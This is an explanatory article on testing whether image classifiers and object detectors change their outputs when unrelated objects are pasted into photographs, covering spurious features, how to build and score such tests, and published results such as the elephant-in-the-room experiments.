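# Do image classifiers react to irrelevant objects? Tests that add unrelated objects to a scene

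## What does it mean for a classifier to depend on something irrelevant?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Many of the best-studied ones learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels ranging from bird species to household goods. A good classifier labels most new photographs correctly, but its accuracy doesn't show which parts of each photograph it used to choose the label. The grass under a cow can change the label, and so can an object pasted beside the cow. Since about 2018, researchers have built tests that measure how often such changes occur.

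Suppose a photograph shows a hummingbird in flight. A copy also has a television, pasted into an empty corner where it covers no part of the bird, and a third picture has the television but no bird. The television is a distractor, meaning an added object that leaves the correct label unchanged. A reliable classifier outputs "hummingbird" for both the original and the copy. For the television alone it should output "television", which is one of ImageNet's labels. If the added object had no label of its own, no answer would be right, because the classifier must always pick a label from its list. The only requirement would then be that it not pick "hummingbird".

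The picture with both objects does contain a television, but ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. A classifier that outputs "television" has therefore picked the wrong object to name, while one that outputs "toaster" has named something that isn't in the picture.

Comparing the pictures gives better evidence than any amount of watching the classifier at work. On a popular view of causation, which Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, set out, one variable causes another if changing the first also changes the second. Training data are a snapshot of the world, so nobody can intervene on them in this way. A tester with an image editor can. If two images differ only in the television and the labels differ too, then the television changed the label. (Or the pasting did: cut-out objects have abrupt edges that ordinary photographs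 lack, so a careful test has to control for them.)

### From pixels to a label

A network processes an image in a series of layers, turning the colours and brightnesses of single pixels into increasingly abstract descriptions (Quanta Magazine, *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*). The last layer before the answer holds a list of numbers, each measuring how strongly the image shows some property. Such a property is called a feature, and might be a beak, a patch of grass or a bird feeder. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) examined a version of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, that has 2,048 of these numbers. In ordinary networks, the numbers correspond only loosely to things people can name. The correspondence is closer in networks whose training included deliberately perturbed images, so Singla and Feizi used one of those to look for features.

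The step from features to labels is plain arithmetic. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of label k as a weighted sum plus a constant:

score(k) = w(k,1) × φ(1) + w(k,2) × φ(2) + … + b(k)

Here φ(j) is the strength of feature j in the image, w(k,j) is the weight of that feature for label k, and b(k) is a constant for label k. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

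An example with invented numbers shows how a television can affect this sum. The bird's beak has strength 4, with weight 2 for "hummingbird" and 1.5 for "jacamar", another long-beaked bird on ImageNet's list, so the original photograph scores 8 for hummingbird and 6 for jacamar. Adding a television raises a "screen" feature from 0 to 3, and this feature has weight −1 for hummingbird and 0 for jacamar. Hummingbird falls to 5, jacamar stays at 6, and the classifier outputs the name of a bird that isn't in the picture. The label changes because the screen lowers the hummingbird score, even though the beak feature is unchanged and the network doesn't associate televisions with jacamars. John Tsotsos, a vision researcher at York University, told Quanta Magazine that by the top of a network there is the potential for "every feature in every location interfering with every possible output".

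Training sets the weights by running labelled images through the network, comparing the output with the labels and adjusting the weights in every layer to make the errors smaller. Nothing in this procedure marks the beak as part of the bird and the leaves as scenery. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images can improve a model's performance. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to learning to discriminate, because a network can do this with any feature that separates the labels in its dataset, without learning what a typical example looks like as a whole. As Bell and Wang note, infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which of them training finds.

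### Core, irrelevant and spurious features

A core feature is part of the labelled object and predicts the label wherever the image comes from. Singla and Feizi call a feature core if it is always part of the object, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, call it core if it predicts the label in every dataset the model might be used on. Features that meet one condition usually meet the other, but there are exceptions. A fire engine's red paint is part of the engine but doesn't predict the label in a town that paints its engines yellow, so it is a weaker candidate for a core feature than the ladder.

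An irrelevant feature does not bear on the correct label. It is spurious if it is also correlated with a label in the training data and the model uses it as evidence for that label. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A bird feeder is correlated with hummingbirds because it often appears with them, though it doesn't imply that one is present. It becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for the hummingbird label, and harmful when a feeder with no bird is enough to produce that label. They found that this does happen.

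Deciding which features are relevant takes human judgement. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet labels and showed crowd workers the images that activated each feature most, with the responsible regions highlighted. The workers said whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or background. By majority vote, they judged that 160 of the 1,160 features were not part of the main object, such as fingers for the label "band aid".

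Cows and grass are the standard example of a correlated feature. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so a network can detect most cows by detecting grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial labelling service a photograph of a cow in an Alpine meadow, and it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For cattle on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, the closest label was "mammal". These examples don't measure how often such failures happen, but they illustrate how a classifier can fail to recognise a cow when the grass is missing.

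By contrast, if someone pastes an umbrella into one in ten training images, chosen at random, seeing the umbrella doesn't change the probability of any label. Zhang and colleagues study a mathematical version of this case. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the core features take the sign of the label, and the strengths of the background features don't depend on the label. They proved that a small network learns the background features even though these don't help it predict the label. The television fits this case only roughly, because ImageNet has a "television" label, so a screen is evidence for that label and, if anything, against "hummingbird".

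Researchers use "spurious" in different ways. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found few papers that use this definition. Authors call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it will not hold in new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it could do harm. Sometimes all four reasons apply, as with a pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token radiology technicians place on the patient. The token sits in a slightly different position at each hospital, so the detector partly predicted the hospital instead of the disease. In other cases, only some of the definitions fit. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both vary with the moon, and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but a forecaster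 could still rely on it for years.

### When the surroundings are evidence

Some of what surrounds an object is useful evidence of what the object is. A silvery blur could be a fish or a knife, but in front of blue-green water it is much more likely to be a fish, and a viewer is right to use that evidence. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition*, show a street scene in which people see a car and a pedestrian, although the pedestrian is the same dark shape as the car, rotated 90 degrees. They write that context matters most when the object is small, hidden or camouflaged.

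In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue on these grounds against treating every regular pairing of object and background as spurious. In one of their examples, a dog is nearly impossible to identify without the owners beside it. In another, a cheetah stands in fresh South African snow, and the background wrongly suggests a snow leopard. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who trained one classifier on ImageNet objects cropped from their surroundings and another on the surroundings alone. The background classifier correctly labeled nearly 75 percent of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

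Whether a feature is relevant depends partly on the picture. Water in the background is good evidence that a blurred object is a fish, but it adds almost nothing when the fish is in sharp focus. A weighted sum can handle both situations if the weight on context is small. Suppose a blurred fish scores 3 for "fish" and 3.2 for "knife". If water adds 1 to "fish", the classifier correctly chooses "fish". A sharp photograph of a fish on a kitchen counter might score 8 for "fish" and 2 for "knife", so adding 1 to "knife" for the kitchen doesn't change the answer. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) propose roughly this arrangement, with strong weights on the object and small but non-zero weights on the background, which acts as a tie-breaker.

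Most of the models that Ying and colleagues trained could not both ignore a misleading background and use a helpful one. The researchers pasted objects from ten categories onto coloured backgrounds or scenes to make two datasets, and trained 170 models on each. They then tested every model with clear objects on random backgrounds, and with degraded objects on their usual backgrounds. Models that did better on one test did worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88. Training methods designed to make a model disregard the background generally raised the first score and lowered the second. The networks were small and the images were artificial composites. The trade-off is also avoidable, since a training method the researchers developed raised one score while the other stayed level. Still, a model that uses the background less does not necessarily recognise objects better.

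Pasting an unrelated object, such as a television, beside a clearly visible bird avoids most of this argument. The classifier doesn't need context to identify the bird, and the television gives no information about what kind of bird it is. If the answer changes to another kind of bird, nobody can defend the change as a sensible use of context.

### What a test score cannot show

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images it has not seen. They get these by splitting one collection at random, so the test images resemble the training images in every respect, including accidental ones. Suppose that 98 of every 100 cow photographs in a collection show grass, and that no photograph without a cow does. A classifier that outputs "cow" for anything with a cow's shape gets every image right. So does one that outputs "cow" for either a cow's shape or grass, but it will also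 label an empty meadow "cow". More generally, if two rules disagree on only 2 percent of the test images, their accuracies can't differ by more than 2 points, however differently they behave on other images, and a larger test set from the same source does not help to tell them apart.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Tests that kept the original arrangement could not have shown which of these rules the network was using.

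Real labels can have the same problem. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet labels for which background regions still point to the label nearly 100 percent of the time after a mask covers the object. For "bearskin", the tall fur hat, the trigger seems to be military uniforms. As long as the test photographs put a guardsman under every bearskin, accuracy will look fine. (The mask can itself distort the result: in one picture of a spider's web, covering a patch was enough to bring on the label "garden spider" after the spider had gone.)

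A classifier's dependence on something irrelevant shows up when the data change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a new country, camera or hospital. Zhang and colleagues formalise the problem by scoring a model on its worst expected error across all the distributions it might face, whereas an ordinary test measures its error on only one. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on other days at the same sites and at nine new sites in the same region. The error rate was 19 percent at the familiar sites and 41 percent at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Background probably does not explain the whole increase, since lighting and camera type also varied, and the error still rose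 from 8 to 20 percent when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animals.

### Early history

Psychologists studied out-of-place objects long before anyone tested neural networks on them. Oliva and Torralba describe an experiment by Palmer, whose subjects identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen counter, and did worse when the object, such as a bass drum, did not belong there. Biederman listed five relations found in a normal scene: objects rest on something, do not occupy the same space, suit the scene, stand where such things usually stand and have the right relative size. Hollingworth and Henderson argued that context biases what people report rather than changing perception itself. Computer-vision researchers mostly used context to rule out implausible detections, and Choi, Torralba and Willsky, in *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, had programs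 find the object that did not fit. In 2018 the emphasis moved to context as a source of error. Beery and colleagues published their wildlife results that year, and Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects from one photograph into another and examined the output of object detectors, programs that locate and name the objects in a scene. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues introduced a systematic way to swap the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested current models by placing objects on backgrounds less and less related to them. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the most closely related backgrounds and the most distant.

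## How is the test run and scored?

The test compares a classifier's answers on the three kinds of picture from the hummingbird example: the clean photograph, the copy with a distractor, and the distractor alone. Scoring the answers takes a few lines of arithmetic, but making the pictures is harder. The copy should differ from the clean photograph only in the distractor, and almost every way of adding an object changes something else.

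### Making the pictures

1. Choose photographs in which one object from the label list is clearly visible and no other listed object is.
2. Choose distractors that have no bearing on the label, with several examples of each kind. If every picture contains the same television, the result may hold only for that television.
3. Cut out each distractor along its outline with a mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to an object.
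4. Fix the distractor's size, as a share of the picture, and a rule for its position before running the classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried each pasted object at many positions, so they could see how the output varied. A tester who does this should report the average, since the worst of many positions will look bad for almost any classifier.
5. Use a second mask, covering the labelled object, to rule out positions where the two would overlap. Many ImageNet classifiers receive only the central part of a photograph, so the distractor also has to lie inside that part.
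6. For the third version, put the distractor on a plain background, or on the original photograph with the labelled object erased and the hole filled. The plain background isolates the distractor. The filled photograph keeps the scenery, which may suggest the label by itself.
7. Run the classifier on every version with the same resizing and cropping, and record the label and the scores for each picture.

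Many ImageNet photographs fail the first step. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for testing. A third of them show objects from more than one label. About 12 percent have a wrong label, including 3.8 percent that show nothing on the label list. A tester can start from the remaining 28,685 photographs, which have exactly one valid label that matches the original. Multiple valid labels are more common in some parts of the dataset. For a selection of 625 labels, about 40 percent of the photographs have several valid labels, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026).

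Cropping is another way to get pictures of one object. Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 crops of single annotated objects by enlarging the box around each object until just before it touched another box. The models they tested were roughly 10 to 14 points less accurate on these crops than on whole photographs, so a tester who uses crops should use them for every version.

People should choose the photographs without looking at the classifier's answers. If they keep only the photographs that the classifier labels correctly before any object is added, accuracy can only go down. The classifier will also have gotten some of those photographs right by a narrow margin, and almost any edit would change its label for them.

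### Four scores

Let f(x) be the label the classifier outputs for picture x. For photograph i of N, x(i) is the clean version, x′(i) is the version with the distractor, and y(i) is the correct label. There are also M pictures of distractors alone, d(1) to d(M). #{…} is the number of pictures for which the statement in braces is true.

clean accuracy = #{f(x(i)) = y(i)} / N

distractor accuracy = #{f(x′(i)) = y(i)} / N

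flip rate = #{f(x′(i)) ≠ f(x(i))} / N

distractor-alone rate for label k = #{f(d(j)) = k} / M

The flip rate is the share of photographs whose predicted label changes when the unrelated object is added. It counts changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong label to another. Subtracting distractor accuracy from clean accuracy understates how many answers changed, because the first two kinds of change offset each other and the third doesn't affect accuracy. The flip rate also doesn't use the correct label, so a tester can compute it for unlabelled photographs.

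### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester adds a television to 1,000 photographs of other things. The classifier labels 900 of the original photographs correctly and 820 of the versions with the television.

| | Right with television | Wrong with television | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Wrong when clean | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

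Accuracy falls by 8 points, but 140 photographs change between right and wrong. If 25 of the 70 photographs in the "wrong both times" cell also change from one wrong label to another, the flip rate is 16.5 percent, about twice the fall in accuracy.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether the fall could be luck. It ignores the 860 photographs that were right both times or wrong both times. If the television had no systematic effect, the other 140 should split about evenly between the two directions, as coin tosses would. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

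(110 − 30)² / (110 + 30) = 6,400 / 140 = 45.7

If the edits had no real effect, this number would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 45.7 less than once in a billion. A test that treated the clean and edited pictures as separate samples would give only 26.6 for the same accuracies. Pairing helps because some photographs are easy to classify in both versions and others are hard in both, and the paired test doesn't count that variation as noise.

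When few answers change, the approximation is less reliable. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p test, which starts from exact coin-toss probabilities and subtracts a correction to make the test less conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the limit, while the ordinary test's sometimes did, reaching at most 5.37 percent. If answers changed on only eight photographs, seven for the worse and one for the better, the ordinary test would give a p-value of 0.034, the mid-p test 0.039 and the older exact test 0.070. At a 0.05 threshold, only the exact test's result would not be significant.

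McNemar's test compares the number of changes in each direction, so it can miss a large effect. If 70 photographs had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though the television had changed at least 14 percent of the answers. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and pairs made by placing one television at ten positions in the same photograph are not. The result applies only to a single trained network. Dietterich compared five tests in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* and found that only McNemar's had an acceptable false-alarm rate when a learning algorithm can be run just once. For algorithms that can run ten times, he preferred a test that also measures how results vary with the choice of training data.

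Adding the television changed the answers, but the cause could be the pasting or whatever the television covered. The tester therefore makes a fourth version, replacing the television with a plain grey patch of the same size, outline and position. Suppose the classifier gets 870 of these right. Then 3 of the 8 points come from editing and covering part of the picture, and the other 5 come from the object being a television. This split is approximate because it assumes that the two effects add up and that a grey patch in the outline of a television is neutral. The 5-point difference also needs its own McNemar test, comparing the patch and television versions of each photograph.

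### Reading the pattern of errors

Pictures of the distractor alone help to explain the errors. In the invented example, suppose that 80 of the 110 new errors are "television", and that the classifier also outputs "television" for most pictures of the television alone. In those 80 cases, the television's features raise the score for "television" above the score for the correct label, while the features of the original object may be as strong as before.

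The other 30 errors are labels such as "jacamar" for a hummingbird. If the classifier never answers "jacamar" when shown the television alone, competition doesn't explain these errors. The likelier cause is interference, in which the television weakens the evidence for the hummingbird and the classifier picks the next-best bird. The clearest evidence of interference would be a distractor that lowers accuracy by more than the neutral patch does, even though the classifier's answers for the distractor alone are scattered or at least don't match the errors.

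Interference can happen at two stages. The television may reduce the hummingbird score through a negative weight, as the "screen" feature did earlier, or it may change the strength of the beak feature. Both produce the same label, so the tester has to compare the feature strengths in the clean and edited pictures to tell which occurred.

A distractor may also trigger the correct label, as a bird feeder does for "hummingbird" in some classifiers. Adding a feeder to hummingbird photographs would then raise accuracy, or leave it unchanged if it was already near 100 percent. The classifier's dependence on the feeder would go unnoticed in the accuracy score, but the distractor-alone rate would reveal it.

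All four scores miss changes that are too small to alter the label. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, in *LANCE*, edited a photograph of a boy wearing a seat belt in the back of a car so that the car became a bus. The classifier's confidence in "seat belt" fell from 97 to 52 percent, but the label stayed the same. Prabhu and colleagues therefore also report the absolute change in confidence in the correct label. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, go further and build a score change into their definition of a spurious feature. Let F(x) be the score of the label under test, before the network converts scores into percentages. They call an irrelevant feature spurious if, for some pair of pictures that differ only in that feature,

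|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ

where τ is a threshold set in advance. They don't require the feature to be correlated with the label in the training data, so the television could count as spurious for "hummingbird" merely because it lowers the score. Since a single pair is enough, the result also depends heavily on τ and on how many pairs the tester tries.

### What else changes when an object goes in

A pasted object has abrupt edges and often has lighting that doesn't match the scene, and a classifier may respond to either. In *AutoHallusion* (2024), a method for testing vision-language models, the researchers pasted a sheep into an office and asked GPT-4V whether the image contained a sheep. The paper lists among its failure cases the model's reply that a sheep "seems to have been digitally added onto a chair". An ordinary classifier can't comment on the editing, so the tester has to measure its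 effect. The tester can do this with the neutral patch if it has the same outline as the distractor. Softer blending also helps, though it can alter pixels near the edge that belong to the original scene.

An added object can also hide useful context. A television that doesn't cover the hummingbird may still hide the flower the bird is feeding from, which the classifier could reasonably have used. The neutral patch hides the same flower, so comparing the patch with the television is fair in this respect.

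Shrinking the labelled object to make room for a distractor can itself lower accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *ImageNet-E*, resized the animals in ImageNet photographs without adding anything. ResNet-50 lost 7 points of accuracy when the animal took up 10 percent of the picture's pixels, and 21 points at 5 percent. Placing the smaller animal at a random position brought the loss to 26 points. The average loss at 5 percent across all the models was 18 points, more than twice the whole effect in the invented example. If the object has to shrink or move, the clean version should show it at the same size and position.

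### Two objects, one label

If each photograph has only one accepted label and the added object is also on the label list, a classifier can be marked wrong for correctly naming that object. Prabhu and colleagues edited a photograph of huskies pulling a dog sled so that schnauzers pulled it instead. ResNet-50's top label changed from "dogsled" to "standard schnauzer", and they suggest that the classifier had rarely seen schnauzers pulling sleds in training. That may be right, but "standard schnauzer" is also an ImageNet label, and it correctly describes the dogs in the edited photograph.

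The usual remedy is to accept the label of any listed object in the picture. Volkov and colleagues compute accuracy this way. If L(i) is the set of valid labels for photograph i, then

accuracy = #{f(x(i)) is in L(i)} / N

They leave out photographs with no valid label and treat duplicate labels, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", as the same.

Whether a test accepts only one label or any valid label can change a study's conclusion. ImageNetV2 is a second test set whose makers followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 classifiers on both sets and found that accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on the new one. About 48 percent of its photographs have several valid labels, against 16 percent in the original by the annotations they used.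 When they accepted any valid label, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 classifiers it was under 1 point, so much of the apparent weakness came from the scoring.

For a distractor test, however, a score that accepts either label is too generous to use alone. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 180 wrong answers are "television": 80 of the new errors and 20 of the old ones. If "television" counts as right, accuracy with the television is 92 percent, higher than the 90 percent on clean photographs. A classifier that ignored every bird and named every television would score 100 percent. A tester should report both the strict score, which measures how often the classifier still names the original object, and the lenient score, which measures how often it names either object.

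Anzaku and colleagues also score labels below the top one. They take the k highest-scoring labels, where k is the number of valid labels in the picture, and check how many are correct. With a hummingbird and a television, k is 2. If the top two labels are "television" and "hummingbird", the classifier has recognised both objects and only ranked them differently from the tester. If they are "television" and "jacamar", it has failed to recognise the hummingbird. To remove clues from the surroundings, the researchers placed between two and nine object crops in separate cells on a black canvas. Classifiers trained with one label per photograph could often identify several of the objects, but their ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which would do best. CaiT-M48, for example, was among the top ten on this task but ranked only 81st on ImageNet.

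A tester can avoid the naming problem by choosing distractors that aren't on the list of labels, but the classifier may then output the label of something that resembles the distractor. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes this in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Its makers removed photographs that fit several of the collection's 200 labels but kept those with other distracting objects. A distractor test can still use photographs with several objects, because the tester knows what the second object is and can check which labels the classifier gives it when it appears alone. The paper's conclusion that such photographs are unsuitable for testing robustness does apply when the distractor is so large that a person might name it first.

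### Other ways to make the pictures

Pasting leaves every pixel of the labelled object unchanged. Newer methods produce more natural pictures, but the tester is less sure what changed.

Li and colleagues edit images with a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise in small steps. To resize an animal, they erase it, fill the hole, and let the model redraw the surroundings while the program puts the resized animal back at every step. This preserves the animal's appearance and adapts the scene to it. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of edited images with those of real photographs. Lower scores mean a closer match, and their method scored 32.59, compared with 50.64 for plain pasting. They also ran the process without requesting any change, and ResNet-50 still lost 2 points of accuracy. Across all models, the loss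 ranged from 0.7 to 4.9 points and was largest for a CLIP model that had no extra training on ImageNet. Because the loss varies by model, each classifier needs its own no-change control.

LANCE edits photographs through language. One model captions a photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the style, such as photo to painting. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. Changing "another object" is closest to a distractor test. The method needs no masks and can produce changes a tester wouldn't have thought of, but it doesn't fix the new object's size or position. Prabhu and colleagues also ran a no-change control. ResNet-50 scored 79.86 percent on both the original photographs and reconstructed copies, and 74.01 percent after the edits, so image generation by itself explains none of the drop.

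Wrong labels could explain much of the 5.8-point drop, though. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible for 95 percent of them. If the edits made the label wrong for the other 5 percent, and ResNet-50 had classified those pictures correctly at its usual rate before the edit, they could account for about 4 of the 5.8 points. Some may have had doubtful labels from the start, which would reduce that figure. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but a 5 percent failure rate is close to the size of the drop. In a typical failure, the edit turned a typewriter into a stapler while the label remained "space bar". Anyone who uses generated edits should have people check the label of every picture, or at least of every picture where the classifier's answer changed and an equal number where it didn't.

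Edits can also change features that the tester meant to leave alone. Chen and colleagues change individual settings inside an image generator, and they chose the set of settings that best separates visual properties. Even so, adding or removing glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows or the shading around them. When an edit clearly changes something relevant to the label, they count the whole edit as relevant so they don't mistake a real change in the object for a spurious one.

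Rendering gives the tester the most control. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) presents software that places three-dimensional models of objects in a virtual scene and photographs them with a virtual camera. The tester can change the pose, distance, lighting, surface texture or background while holding the rest fixed. The object has no cut edges and is lit the same way as the scene. In one experiment, the researchers filled a virtual coffee mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier, ResNet-18, gave the same answer for every mixture at only 21 percent of the camera positions, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One of the researchers went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

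Testing with virtual objects requires first building a good model of each one. On a plain white background, ResNet-18 recognised the virtual mug only 13 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for photographs of real mugs, and the virtual bowl 18 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for real bowls. It recognised the virtual banana more often than real ones, at 97 percent compared with 82. If the classifier rarely recognises a virtual object even without distractors, adding them can't lower its accuracy much, so that virtual object is nearly useless for a distractor test.

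Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some of their rendered scenes in a real studio to see whether the classifier would also fail on photographs. For each object, they used five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, arranged the real object to match, and photographed it. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, 85 percent of the time, but less often for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill. These scenes mostly had one object against a background. The software can also place several objects together at chosen distances, which a distractor test needs, but they left that for later work.

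## What happens when an unrelated object is pasted into a scene?

In 2018, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a man playing a video game in his living room. They put it in different places and ran the same program on each version. In the original photograph, the program found a person, a couch, a television, a chair and some books. With the elephant added, it sometimes labelled the chair "couch", and in some versions it no longer found the books or a cup. It labelled the elephant "chair" in one version and missed it in several others. Quanta Magazine reported that some of the errors involved objects far from the elephant.

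The program was an object detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. The living-room result is easier to interpret than a classifier's error would be, because a detector can report every object in the picture, so detecting the elephant doesn't require it to miss the cup.

Some of the errors can't occur in a classifier, which has no boxes to misplace or discard. But detectors and classifiers extract features from pixels in much the same way, and a classifier does even less to separate one object's features from another's. ResNet-50, for example, averages each feature over the whole picture before it computes the label scores, so the average mixes the elephant's features with the chair's.

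### Sliding an object across a photograph

Rosenfeld and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects from 80 categories. They picked two photographs at random, cut a random object out of one along its outline, and pasted it into the other at positions 10 pixels apart, which produced about a thousand pictures per pair. They tested five detectors, all trained on COCO and now long out of date. The detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false detections, ranged from 21 to 43.

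The strongest detector made some odd errors. When a keyboard was pasted into a picture of hot dogs on a table, it detected the keyboard but labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. When the keyboard was placed elsewhere, it detected a couch under the table or a teddy bear in place of a hot dog. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked the pictures by how many new categories appeared and took their published examples from that ranking, so the examples show how bad the errors can be but give little indication of how common they are.

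To measure frequency, they took 29 photographs and moved an object across each in steps of 5 pixels. For every position, they matched the boxes in the edited picture with boxes of the same category in the original, and computed a match score:

S = (sum of the overlaps of matched boxes) / max(n′ − 1, n)

n is the number of boxes in the original picture, and n′ is the number in the edited one. The 1 accounts for the pasted object's own box. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes have an overlap of 1. Suppose the detector finds five objects in the original. After the edit, it finds the elephant and four of the original objects but misses the cup. If each of those four has an overlap of 0.95 with its original box, the score is (4 × 0.95) / 5 = 0.76.

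A position counts as affected if it falls below a threshold. The percentages of affected positions were:

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring changes of category | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No original object covered at all | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

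At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6 percent of positions, and at 4.5 percent when it covered none of them. At 0.99, the figures are 75.6 and 22.4 percent. They are much higher because the strictest threshold counts tiny movements of a box as changes. If a box 100 pixels square moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with the original is 0.98, which is below 0.99. Of the 22.4 percent, 13.4 points appear only when the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99. These changes are box movements too small for a viewer to notice, and almost none can be missing objects.

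The paper defines the threshold in two ways, which affects how to read the table's results at lenient thresholds. In the text, the threshold applies to the match score, so losing the cup, which gives a score of 0.76, would not count at 0.5. In the table's caption, it is the smallest overlap at which two boxes match, so losing the cup would count at every threshold. Under the text's definition, the 4.5 percent includes only positions where the detector lost or misplaced much of the scene, and smaller losses would be more common.

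A rate of 4.5 percent is low, but it would still give about 45 striking pictures among a thousand positions. The estimate is rough because neighbouring positions give nearly identical pictures and there were only 29 photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not paste in a neutral patch for comparison, so we can't tell from the table how much of the effect comes from the object and how much from editing the picture.

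### The cat and the zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues thought the main cause was feature interference, in which features from one part of a picture alter the label of an object in another part. They illustrated this with another detector, YOLOv3, which had drawn a box around a partly visible cat and labelled it "zebra". The label stayed "zebra" when they blacked out everything outside the box, but became "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat. Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog".

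The cat's own pixels were the same throughout, so other pixels must have changed the label. Removing the scene outside the box didn't correct the original error, so its source was inside the box. Adding noise showed that pixels outside the box can also affect the label. This is possible because each position in a network's internal map responds to a large area of the picture, usually larger than the object there. However, these results come from one cat, and neither a black surround nor random noise resembles anything in the training photographs.

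### Which explanation fits?

Besides interference, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested five possible causes: covered objects, unnatural edges, pooling, learned context and the way detectors discard overlapping boxes. Later experiments help to judge these suggestions.

Covering existing objects clearly matters, since the share of affected positions at 0.5 falls by more than three quarters when the pasted object touches nothing. But errors also occur without covering. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) never let an inserted object overlap an existing one. They tested eight detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and 38,345 of 292,206 pictures (13.1 percent) produced errors. That rate doesn't estimate the effect of unrelated objects in random places, because Wang and Su inserted objects of a category already in the picture,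 placed them beside existing objects, and searched for more failures wherever they found one. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) rules out covering more thoroughly by adding the distractor on a blank strip beside the original picture, though its pictures are mathematical diagrams.

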